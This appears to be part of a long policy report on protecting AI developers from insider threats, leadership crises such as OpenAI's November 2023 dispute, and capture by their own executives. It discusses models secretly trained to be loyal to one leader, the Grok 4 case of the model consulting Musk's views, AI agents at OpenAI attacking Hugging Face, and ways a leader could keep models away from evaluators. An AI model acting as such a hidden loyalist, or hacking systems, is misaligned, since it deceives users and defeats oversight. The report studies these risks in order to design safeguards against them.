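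Halden's investigators, who read the logs, shouldn't report to managers whom a whistleblower might embarrass. They could answer to a committee of the board instead. Managers would have to give a written reason to search a particular employee's messages, and the committee would record every request. Investigators could suspend a suspected spy's access within minutes, but Halden couldn't dismiss anyone until that person had seen the allegation in writing and an independent reviewer had examined the evidence. The suspension would protect Halden from a real spy during the inquiry, and Halden could still restore an honest employee's access afterwards. The arrangement fails if the chief executive controls the committee.

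## Why is a developer with unstable leadership hard to protect?

A board committee can supervise Halden's investigators only while everyone agrees who sits on the board. Other safeguards also depend on leaders, because somebody has to decide who may copy the weights, whom to investigate and how much to spend. Leadership is unstable when people contest control of an organisation, when control changes abruptly, or when it rests on one person whom nobody can check. Protection may then weaken just as spies and saboteurs get a better opportunity.

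People have mostly made this argument indirectly. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI during its leadership crisis of November 2023. In "The Project", part IV of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*, he objects to "random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button". He thinks that AI needs a sane chain of command, which only the government can provide, and that start-ups cannot withstand all-out espionage alone. He does not claim that either problem causes the other.

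*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, cites a former OpenAI researcher who said the board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company", although some current employees disagreed. The report recommends setting up a chain of command, with checks on the people at the top, before anyone needs it. Otherwise a small group could corrupt the whole project, and as AI agents take over research, a single person might be able to do so.

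The argument is that security rules get their authority from leaders, so the rules weaken when staff don't know whose orders to follow. OpenAI's leadership crisis is the best-documented case for testing this.

### Five days in November 2023

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Investors in the for-profit arm, created in 2019, had to accept that the founding charter "always comes first", according to Fortune (2023). The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, leaving six: the chief executive, Sam Altman; the president, Greg Brockman; the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the outsiders made a majority of four, which would not have been enough on the old board of nine.

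In public, the board accused Altman only of not being "consistently candid". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives more detail. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also didn't tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. They were surprised to find that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he didn't benefit from it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told board members she had doubts about his leadership.

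| Day | What happened | Chief executive that night |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board dismisses Altman at about noon. Brockman and three senior researchers resign. | Murati (interim) |
| Saturday 18 November | The board agrees in principle to resign and take Altman back, but misses the deadline. | Murati |
| Sunday 19 November | Altman and Brockman negotiate at OpenAI's offices, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The board appoints Emmett Shear instead. | Shear |
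| Monday 20 November | Microsoft announces a new research team for Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. Staff threaten to follow them. | Shear |
| Tuesday 21 November | The two sides agree on a new board and on Altman's return. | Shear |
| Wednesday 22 November | Altman returns. | Altman |

In Monday's letter, 745 of about 770 employees (97 percent) threatened to leave unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Even Sutskever signed, and he publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Microsoft could therefore have hired almost all the staff of a leading AI developer without buying the company.

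The new interim board consisted of D'Angelo, the economist Lawrence Summers and the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, who chaired it. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the firm concluded that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. The New Yorker later reported that nobody had released a written report, so outsiders can't assess how the firm reached that conclusion.

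### Who was at fault?

People who side with the old board see a failed check on a chief executive. OpenAI had promised that its directors could put the charter ahead of profit, but when they dismissed Altman, staff and investors reversed the decision within five days. The letter is also weaker evidence of support for Altman than it looks. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't back him. The crisis also endangered a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion.

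Altman's supporters can reply that the board caused the disruption. Four directors dismissed him with five to ten minutes' notice, barely explained why, and named two successive replacements in three days. They nearly drove most of the staff out of a strategically important company. Nadella called the change of directors a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance".

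The misreported safety approvals were serious, because a board that can't trust its chief executive's word on safety can't supervise security either. But the directors needed the staff's cooperation to use their power, and they did little to win it. Whichever side was right, for five days the people with formal authority over OpenAI could not count on anyone to carry out their decisions.

### How a dispute weakens security

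Suppose Halden's board dismisses the chief executive and he refuses to accept it. The board tells the head of security to close his accounts, and he tells her to keep them open. Obeying either order means taking a side, and she may lose her job if that side loses. OpenAI could face a similar problem. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the company's day-to-day security decisions in 2026. Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023, so OpenAI might lose one of its main security decision-makers if that crisis happened again.

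Access rights become unclear too, because they usually depend on someone's job. RAND's rule that a senior executive must help approve any copy of the full weights doesn't settle whose approval counts when two people claim to be that executive. Administrators may also hesitate to close the accounts of a leader who could return within days.

A mass departure could leave too few people to operate the safeguards. Suppose 20 of OpenAI's 770 employees had been authorised to copy the weights, and everyone who signed the letter had left. If the 20 were as likely to sign as their colleagues, the chance that at least two of them remained would be only about 13 percent. If fewer than two remained, the company would have to suspend its two-person rule or quickly authorise people it had never vetted for the job. In practice many signatories would probably have stayed, but losing even a quarter of them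 would have been serious.

Departing staff also take knowledge with them. Bruegel's *The turmoil at OpenAI reveals underlying structural tensions in the AI industry* concludes that skilled employees are the scarcest resource in AI development and that their choices determine who wins. Researchers interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* generally believed that a single insight could let a rival train a frontier model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. A confidentiality agreement makes it illegal to share such an insight, but 745 departing employees would still remember what they had learned.

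A leadership crisis also helps recruiters, because employees may fear for the value of their shares and feel that the company has betrayed its purpose. A foreign intelligence service that poses as a start-up attracts less suspicion when everyone is getting job offers. But developers face pressure from recruiters even when their leadership is stable. When Meta was pursuing OpenAI's researchers in 2025, OpenAI gave its staff a compulsory holiday, which Gizmodo interpreted as an attempt to get them away from recruiters.

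Factions within a company can use monitoring against each other. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages on Altman, at the board's request, from internal messages, documents and photographs. Directors are entitled to investigate a chief executive, but software that lets investigators search messages for a spy also lets one faction find out who supports the other. Once employees suspect it is being used this way, honest ones have good reason to avoid channels that keep a record, which makes the logs less useful for catching anyone.

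Security projects can also lapse when their sponsor leaves. Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In July 2023 the company promised this work a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites departures like these as a sign that the company had not kept its promise. Leike complained publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power, so OpenAI was apparently falling short of the promise before the two left.

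### What is known about security that week

Published accounts of the crisis barely mention security. On the Sunday, Altman posted a photograph of himself at OpenAI's offices wearing a visitor's badge, so the company had apparently changed his building access. It is unclear whether anyone changed his computer access, checked for unusual downloads or limited what the 745 employees who might leave could copy.

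No theft or sabotage is known to have happened during those five days. This is only mildly reassuring, because such incidents can easily stay hidden. Earlier that year, an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about GPT-4, and OpenAI did not tell the public at the time.

The months after a crisis may add more risk than the crisis itself. Suppose again that 100 people have access to the weights, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised in an ordinary year. The chance of at least one compromise in any five days is about 0.14 percent. A five-day crisis that makes compromise ten times as likely raises that chance to about 1.4 percent. If bitterness afterwards doubles the ordinary risk for six months, the chance over those months rises from about 5 percent to about 10 percent.

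The bitterness at OpenAI lasted. Six months later, after several prominent employees had quit and accused the company of abandoning its principles, Fortune (2024) described it as "on the brink of a civil war".

### The warnings OpenAI's leaders received

In autumn 2026, the New York Times and Reuters published separate investigations into how OpenAI had handled security warnings. The Times's article, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, appeared on 29 September. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no new protections.

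Outsiders also struggled to get OpenAI to listen to their security warnings. In July researchers at the security company Hacktron used one of Anthropic's models to break into OpenAI's systems, then told OpenAI how they had done it. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and the company paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose all of a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a compromised device. Frenkel and colleagues found that the report made no progress until one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company.

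*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (Reuters, 2026) cites five people who said employees had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, beginning before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

One of their worries was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their work. Its complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Three people also said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where it tests models.

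Aschenbrenner titled his 2023 memo on espionage "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after an outsider took details about GPT-4. Another former OpenAI researcher told the investigators for *America's Superintelligence Project* about two security flaws. One gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy them out undetected. He said management knew about both flaws and left them unfixed for months.

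OpenAI disputes much of this account. It told Reuters that the shared repository does not contain its model weights, that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. It also said the intruder in 2023 had reached only messaging channels open to the whole company. A spokeswoman said OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. A spokesman told the Times that the company takes every report seriously and acted immediately on the flaws outside researchers had found, but that it needs to move faster.

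The evidence suggests that the critics were at least partly right, although most are anonymous and a large company gets many warnings that turn out to be wrong. The Times's reporters saw the emails, and the danger the two employees described was close to what happened in July. OpenAI responded in August, when Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. That effort depends on leaders who continue to support it, and a successor could move the engineers back within a week.

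### Upheavals at Inflection and Stability AI

In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's roughly 70 employees, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. It also paid Inflection about $650 million, largely for the right to use its models. Inflection kept its name and its model weights but lost most of the people who knew how to build a better model. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff four months earlier could have done roughly the same to that larger developer.

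Emad Mostaque resigned as chief executive of Stability AI, which makes image generators, after several leading researchers had left. Some of them founded Black Forest Labs, which released a competing image generator in August 2024. Stability had already published the weights of its best-known models, so its main remaining secret was how to make better ones, and the people who left knew much of that.

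No sabotage has come to light in either case. The two upheavals are evidence that key staff can leave together and take their knowledge with them, which is one part of the instability argument, but not for the claims about unclear access rights or monitoring. Both also happened lawfully and in public, so an army that relied on either company would at least have known it had a problem.

### Is instability really the cause?

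Unstable leadership does not explain the warnings at OpenAI well. Employees were complaining before ChatGPT came out, which was a year before the leadership crisis. Executives dismissed the emails in 2026, when Altman had been back for more than two years. Competition better explains both the complaints and the dismissal. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security."

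Companies with stable leadership have also had serious failures. Google took about 19 months to catch Linwei Ding and had the same chief executive throughout. In October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached channels where employees discussed sensitive details of their models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contacts and basic account records.

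The argument that unstable leadership makes a developer hard to protect is also hard to test if "instability" includes having a leader whom nobody can check. Leadership would then count as unstable whether the board fought the leader or was too weak to do so, and almost any failure at OpenAI would seem to confirm the argument. A testable version has to cover only disputes and abrupt changes of leadership, and treat unchecked power as a separate problem.

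Known thefts are too rare for counting them to settle even this narrower claim. Suppose a developer normally discovers one serious insider incident every ten years, and an upheaval doubles the rate. Ten developers that each had a year of upheaval would discover two incidents on average instead of one. But they would discover two or more about 26 percent of the time even if upheaval made no difference.

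Routine measurements would be more useful, such as how long former employees keep their access, how many sensitive changes go through with only one approval, and how quickly engineers fix serious flaws. Suppose Halden takes an average of ten days to fix a flaw before a leadership crisis and 25 days afterwards. Over the same period, a rival with no crisis goes from 12 days to 20 because AI tools are finding more flaws everywhere. This suggests that Halden would have slowed by about eight days anyway, and that the crisis accounts for about seven of its extra 15.

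Even that comparison could be misleading, because a badly run company is more likely both to lose its leader and to neglect security. The best cases to study would be companies whose chief executive suddenly died or fell ill, since that has nothing to do with how well the company protects itself. There are too few frontier developers for such a study, but researchers could look at banks or defence contractors.

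Developers already have most of these data but rarely publish them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that they report on their insider defences confidentially to regulators, since the details could help a malicious employee. A regulator with such reports from several companies could make the comparison. It would have many weaknesses to look for, because even leading developers have admitted that they cannot yet stop sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

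Until someone does this, instability is best regarded as a plausible way for weak security to get worse, not as a good explanation of why it was weak to begin with. Stability also has risks, because a chief executive who ignores every warning and whom nobody can remove may do more damage over five years than a five-day dispute would.

### The nuclear chain of command in 1974

The United States once faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, which only the president can order the military to use. By early August 1974 Richard Nixon was close to losing office over the Watergate scandal, and some officials worried about his state of mind. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, later said he had told military commanders to check with him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, before carrying out any unusual order from the president. The evidence for this is mostly his recollection and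 press reports.

Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974, and Gerald Ford took over the same day. The law named the successor and officers owed their obedience to the office of president, so nobody had to negotiate over who controlled the weapons. OpenAI's staff had nothing comparable to rely on in November 2023, when they had three chief executives in five days and the board that appointed them was itself about to be replaced.

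Schlesinger's precaution is a less encouraging model. He had no clear legal authority to put himself between the president and the armed forces. If the precaution worked, it was because he was trustworthy and nobody tested it. At Halden, an executive who quietly told engineers to ignore the chief executive might be preventing a disaster or seizing control, and the engineers would have trouble telling which.

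A second person also has fewer chances to intervene with AI than with nuclear weapons. *America's Superintelligence Project* points out that the operators of a nuclear weapon mainly decide where to aim it and whether to launch it, whereas a model accepts almost any instruction. An officer can delay one launch order, but nobody can personally review the thousands of requests that a developer's staff and agents make every hour. The paper suggests borrowing the nuclear practice of sometimes delegating narrowly defined decisions to commanders, with extra checks. A developer could list in advance which decisions its operators may make alone and which need several leaders to agree.

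The comparison between an AI developer and a missile crew fails most clearly on theft. Unlike the crew, the developer's staff could take home a copy of what they work on, and a rival could offer all of them better-paid jobs within days.

Halden could still copy the part that worked, which was settling the rules in advance. For example, if two people claim to be in charge, the company's software could stop everyone from copying the weights, widening access or deleting logs until the dispute is over. The servers that an army relies on would keep running. A five-day freeze like this would have disrupted OpenAI very little in 2023, though it would not have stopped 745 people from taking what they knew to Microsoft.

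## What could stop a leader from capturing a developer?

A freeze on copying Halden's weights would help in a leadership dispute only if the chief executive could not switch it off. Most security rules depend on the support of a company's leaders, so they offer much less protection against a leader who wants to capture the company or its models.

### Why executives are a special kind of insider

An engineer who wants to misuse Halden's model has to get past the security controls, but the chief executive can order someone to change them. He could ask for a copy of the model without its safety training, on a server that the security team does not monitor. That request would look alarming from a junior engineer, but employees might assume the chief executive was preparing for a secret government contract, and few would feel entitled to ask for proof. If the head of security objects, he can dismiss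 her, and her successor will know that she lost the job for objecting.

Prosecution is probably a weaker deterrent for a leader than for an engineer, because computer-crime law mostly covers people who use systems without permission, and the leader is the one who grants permission.

A leader probably can't retrain a frontier model alone. He needs engineers to do the work, administrators to move the weights and lawyers to defend it afterwards. Any of them might refuse or tell someone.

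### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this weakness. They are mainly concerned with a small group seizing a whole country, and they count the leaders of AI companies among the people who might try, along with heads of state and military officers. They start from the observation that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. The argument then has three steps:

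1. **AI replaces the people whose cooperation was a check.** A leader with enough capable AI agents would not have to persuade staff to go along with him. This is a forecast. Agents already do some of a developer's work, but CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that AI cannot yet produce its own successors without people.
2. **Someone makes the AI loyal to one person.** This could happen openly, if an organisation trains its models to obey its head, or through a secret loyalty. The open version needs no new technology. A model that schemes for its principal on its own initiative is still a forecast, since experiments have tested only simple cases.
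3. **A few people have exclusive access to the strongest models.** This is partly true already, because developers use new models internally for weeks before they release them. It is a forecast that such a model would be far enough ahead to let its users overpower everyone else.

The steps also reinforce each other. A leader with exclusive access to a model that could do AI research might use it to make the next model loyal to him without involving any engineers.

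A rough calculation shows why the first step matters so much. Suppose that capturing Halden requires help from 50 employees, and that each independently has a 5 percent chance of exposing the plan. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. If agents do most of the work and the leader needs only five employees, that chance rises to 77 percent. The agents that replaced the other 45 would add little protection, because copies of one model would probably all comply or all refuse, and whoever trains the model largely determines which they do.

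Staff are an unreliable check even without AI, though. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back a chief executive the board had fired.

The forecasts matter less for capturing a company than for capturing a country. Halden's chief executive could seize its servers today with the help of a few loyal administrators. He would struggle to keep the servers, because a court could order him to hand them over and the police could enter the data centre. Only a leader with far more capable AI than anyone has now could hope to resist a government. Until such AI exists, the more realistic dangers are a reorganisation that lawyers approve and nobody reverses, or a quiet change to a model that people already trust.

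### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the best-known example of a model that deferred to its owner. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of its 64 citations concerned Elon Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch then found the same pattern on several other contested subjects.

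Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he reproduced the result on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. Grok searched X, Musk's social network, for Musk's posts on the conflict and replied "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked which side "one" should support, Grok ran several general searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

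Willison found nothing about Musk in xAI's standing instructions, which told Grok to look for sources from all sides of a controversy. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and added an instruction that answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI also said the behaviour was not its desired policy and it was working on a fix to the model itself.

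This is weak evidence that anyone meant Grok to favour Musk. The behaviour came and went with small changes in wording, and any user who looked could see Grok's searches, which a secret loyalty would need to hide. The behaviour also has a plausible innocent explanation. Intent is still possible, because xAI could have taught the model this habit in training, which outsiders can't inspect.

Whether or not it was intended, the incident suggests that this kind of influence could be hard to detect. Outsiders noticed that Grok was consulting its owner's views because its reasoning was visible. If a model did this without writing it down, outsiders would have to infer it from thousands of answers, and even then they might not know whether anyone had planned it.

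### Who can remove each check?

A check on a leader is worth little if the leader can remove it. Most of the existing ones also have no record of restraining anybody at the top:

| Check | Who could remove or weaken it | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Whoever elects the directors | OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and he returned within five days |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reportedly, the founders and employees together | It has appointed directors, but is not known to have removed any |
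| OpenAI Foundation | Its own directors, within terms agreed with two states | Its predecessor dismissed Altman |
| Vote among Anthropic's founders | The founders | No known vote against a chief executive |
| Published rules for models | The company | No known refusal of a leader's attempt at capture |
| Outside auditors and embedded evaluators | The company that lets them in | They have investigated AI agents, but no leader as far as is known |
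| Approval rules that bind executives | Whoever runs the software | No known case |

A check that has never been used may still deter people, but its lack of use doesn't show whether it would work. The check with the best-documented use did not work.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic published its plans for who would control the company on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, however many other shares exist. Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders, owns that share. Each founder who remains has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

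The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, holds a different special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

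A columnist complains in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders will have "zero voice" and must trust the founders to do right by humanity. That is nearly true for votes decided by a simple majority. But public shareholders would not necessarily be a good check on capture, because they might push the company to move faster or sell to anyone who paid enough. Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It acknowledges in its filing that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

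The seven-way vote limits Amodei, who needs the support of three other founders to direct the share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, now the owner of xAI, whose listing concentrated power in Musk. One of the other Anthropic founders is Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair.

That limit weakens as founders leave. A majority is four votes when six or seven founders remain, three when four or five remain, and two when three remain. If the last three included both Amodeis, the siblings could direct 50.1 percent of the votes by themselves. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the share expires only after there have been fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days and another 450 days have passed. One or two people might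 control it during those roughly 18 months.

Even so, controlling the Class F share does not give someone control of Anthropic, because the trust still chooses most of the directors. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees vote on such matters through another class of share, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Anthropic's staff could therefore help the founders remove the trust's power or prevent them from doing so. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, so the trustees would be unwise to count on employees' support in a dispute with a popular chief executive.

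Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, and its nominations and governance committee does not have to be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* An arrangement meant to limit the executives has therefore given one of them a seat that an independent director would normally hold. This probably matters little while the trustees use their own judgement about whom to appoint, and more if they come to rely on the committee's suggestions.

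### The OpenAI Foundation and controlling shareholders

OpenAI's non-profit parent became the OpenAI Foundation when the company reorganised in October 2025. The Foundation can appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors, and its safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated some of these terms, so OpenAI's leaders would have trouble dropping them quietly. Anthropic's trust lacks this outside protection.

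The Foundation's membership weakens its oversight of the company. When the new structure began, almost all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Directors who have approved a decision at the company are poor judges of it at the Foundation.

Some developers lack even this much separation. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so if the board dismissed him, he would probably replace it. Voting control like his makes it hard for a rival to push a leader out, but it also leaves almost nobody inside the company who can stop him.

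### Rules for models, and people who check them

If AI agents replace employees who would be reluctant to help with a coup, one remedy is to train the agents to refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend this, and also recommend that developers let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should behave, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

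Such a rule could frustrate an executive who tried to use the ordinary model. It is much weaker against an executive who can order a different model, and the constitution covers only Anthropic's main, generally available models. Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution. Publication helps a little, because journalists and employees would notice if the sentence about Anthropic disappeared, though they would not notice if the company changed the training without changing the published rules.

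Outside evaluators could look for that discrepancy. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, have the best chance because they may see the training data and talk to the people who prepare it. Anthropic has committed to accepting them whatever its rivals do, though thezvi notes that the company will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

But evaluators enter with the company's permission, and OpenAI already limits whom its assessors may talk to. A leader planning something improper would presumably keep the relevant model out of the evaluators' agreement. To make that harder, Halden could give its evaluators a complete list of the models running on its chips, taken directly from the software that schedules the work. They could then ask about any model nobody had shown them. If Halden ended the agreement, the evaluators should be free to say so publicly, which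 would at least alert an army that relied on Halden's models.

### Approval rules that bind the chief executive

The most direct check against capture is a rule that nobody, whatever their rank, can act alone to copy a model's weights or alter its training. RAND's two-person rule is a good start, but it was designed with subordinates in mind, and a chief executive can get around it by replacing an approver with a friend.

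The rule therefore has to cover changes to the list of approvers. Halden could require a 30-day delay before a new approver's vote counts, and notify every director on the first day. It could also have an outside party, such as a law firm or its data centre operator, hold one of the cryptographic keys needed to copy the weights. An emergency override would defeat these safeguards if executives could use it without anyone else's consent.

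Rules like these can fail if employees are too intimidated to follow them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which US intelligence agencies test the security of AI developers' infrastructure. One useful test would be sending engineers a fake but convincing order from the chief executive to skip an approval. If most engineers obeyed, the company would know that the chief executive could bypass the rule.

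### What the White House accord asks for

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of its wording, which commits each company to four layers of control:

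- **Monitoring.** The company watches what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This body makes its own assessment of the same controls.
- **An independent committee of the board.** The directors on it receive reports from everyone else and see that the company acts on them.

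The board committee is the part most relevant to capture because it lets auditors report to someone besides the chief executive. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If one shareholder elects a company's directors, such a committee depends on that shareholder's goodwill.

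The accord also leaves each company a lot of discretion. It creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A leader with something to hide could choose a friendly auditor and a narrow test.

The signatories promise to make sure that their technology "behaves as intended", but the quoted text leaves open whose intention counts. A model that a chief executive had secretly made loyal to himself would behave as he intended. An explicit ban on hidden loyalties, including to the company's own leaders, would close that gap. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so Congress or a regulator could still add such a ban.

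### Can strong checks do harm?

A serious objection from people who run companies is that a developer that needs several signatures for everything may be unable to act when it has to, and a rival or hostile state will not wait for it. The checks also give power to whoever operates them. Trustees, auditors and key-holders are unelected, and they can be bribed, threatened or wrong.

Deadlock depends heavily on how many people have to agree. Suppose Halden appoints five people to consider requests to copy the weights. Each has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable for an honest request or wrongly refusing it, and a 20 percent chance of giving in to a dishonest chief executive. If they decide independently, the results are:

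| Approval needed from | Honest request succeeds | Dishonest request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 90% | 20% |
| Any three of the five | 99% | 5.8% |
| Any four of the five | 92% | 0.7% |
| All five | 59% | 0.03% |

The objection is persuasive against a rule that requires approval from all five people, which would block two in five honest requests. It fails against a rule that requires approval from any three, which would deadlock less often than a single approver and be harder to abuse.

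Collecting even three signatures may take too long in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the urgent task was to stop them. Halden could let any one of its duty engineers stop a group of agents, and keep the slower procedure for actions that are hard to reverse, such as copying the weights or changing who can approve copying them. A disloyal engineer could misuse the power to stop agents, so the servers an army relies on would need separate protection.

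Preventing capture of the checks themselves is harder, and remedies tend to create new ways to take control. If Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trust, that power is a sensible safeguard against rogue trustees but a loophole if the founders go wrong. The board's planned structure has a similar flaw. Once the founders' special share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Anyone who had to win control through those elections would need two of them to replace a majority. This delays a hostile takeover, but it could also delay the removal of a board that someone already controlled.

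Dividing the power to appoint people helps more than adding committees. Suppose Halden has three checks, each with a 50 percent chance of stopping a capture. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 percent. But if the chief executive chose everyone involved, all three may fail for the same reason, and the chance could be little better than 50 percent. Halden's trustees could choose some directors, its evaluators could name their own replacements, and a major customer, such as an army, could require in its contract that it choose one of the people who hold the keys.

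## Should the state protect or control AI developers?

An army that holds one of the keys to Halden's weights could block a rogue chief executive. It could also withhold the key until Halden dropped a restriction the army disliked. Most government help has this drawback, because officials who can protect a developer can usually pressure it too.

Some people would therefore leave security to the companies. Others would have the state supply intelligence, vetting and standards while the companies stay in charge, and some would have the state run frontier development itself. Still others worry most that the state could capture the technology. American policy in 2026 mostly offers developers help, but one clause treats them as suspects.

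### Leaving it to the companies

Halden's engineers know which of their internal tools can reach the model weights, and they can change a permission in an afternoon. A government office might need months to learn the same system, and Halden might have replaced it by then. Companies can also hire the best people from any country, and they have a commercial reason to guard weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

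OpenAI's response to the recorder in its conference room supports this view. Its staff found the device themselves and used one of the company's AI products to identify a suspect, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Here's what we know about the man* (2026).

But a company can only dismiss a suspected spy. OpenAI needed the FBI to make an arrest, and Twitter reportedly learned about a suspected Saudi spy on its staff from Western intelligence officials. OpenAI's executives also reportedly set aside security warnings, which suggests that companies have too little incentive to pay for security.

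### What the US government offers

The case for giving the state a supporting role is that neither it nor the company can protect the weights well alone, because each knows things the other doesn't. Halden knows its own systems, while an intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has just recruited someone in Halden's city.

This is the main idea behind the security provisions in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It gave four officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure America's most advanced AI. The four are the secretaries of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary) and energy, the director of national intelligence, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The help may include:

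- intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which friendly experts attack AI systems to find their weaknesses
- assistance with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and computer security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

The NSA contributes through its AI Security Center. The director of national intelligence must also prioritize collecting information about foreign AI that threatens the United States. The memorandum is addressed to the FBI's director, among others, but gives the bureau no task. The bureau's role comes from its existing powers to investigate spies and thieves. In the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), FBI director Kash Patel calls protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence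 priorities.

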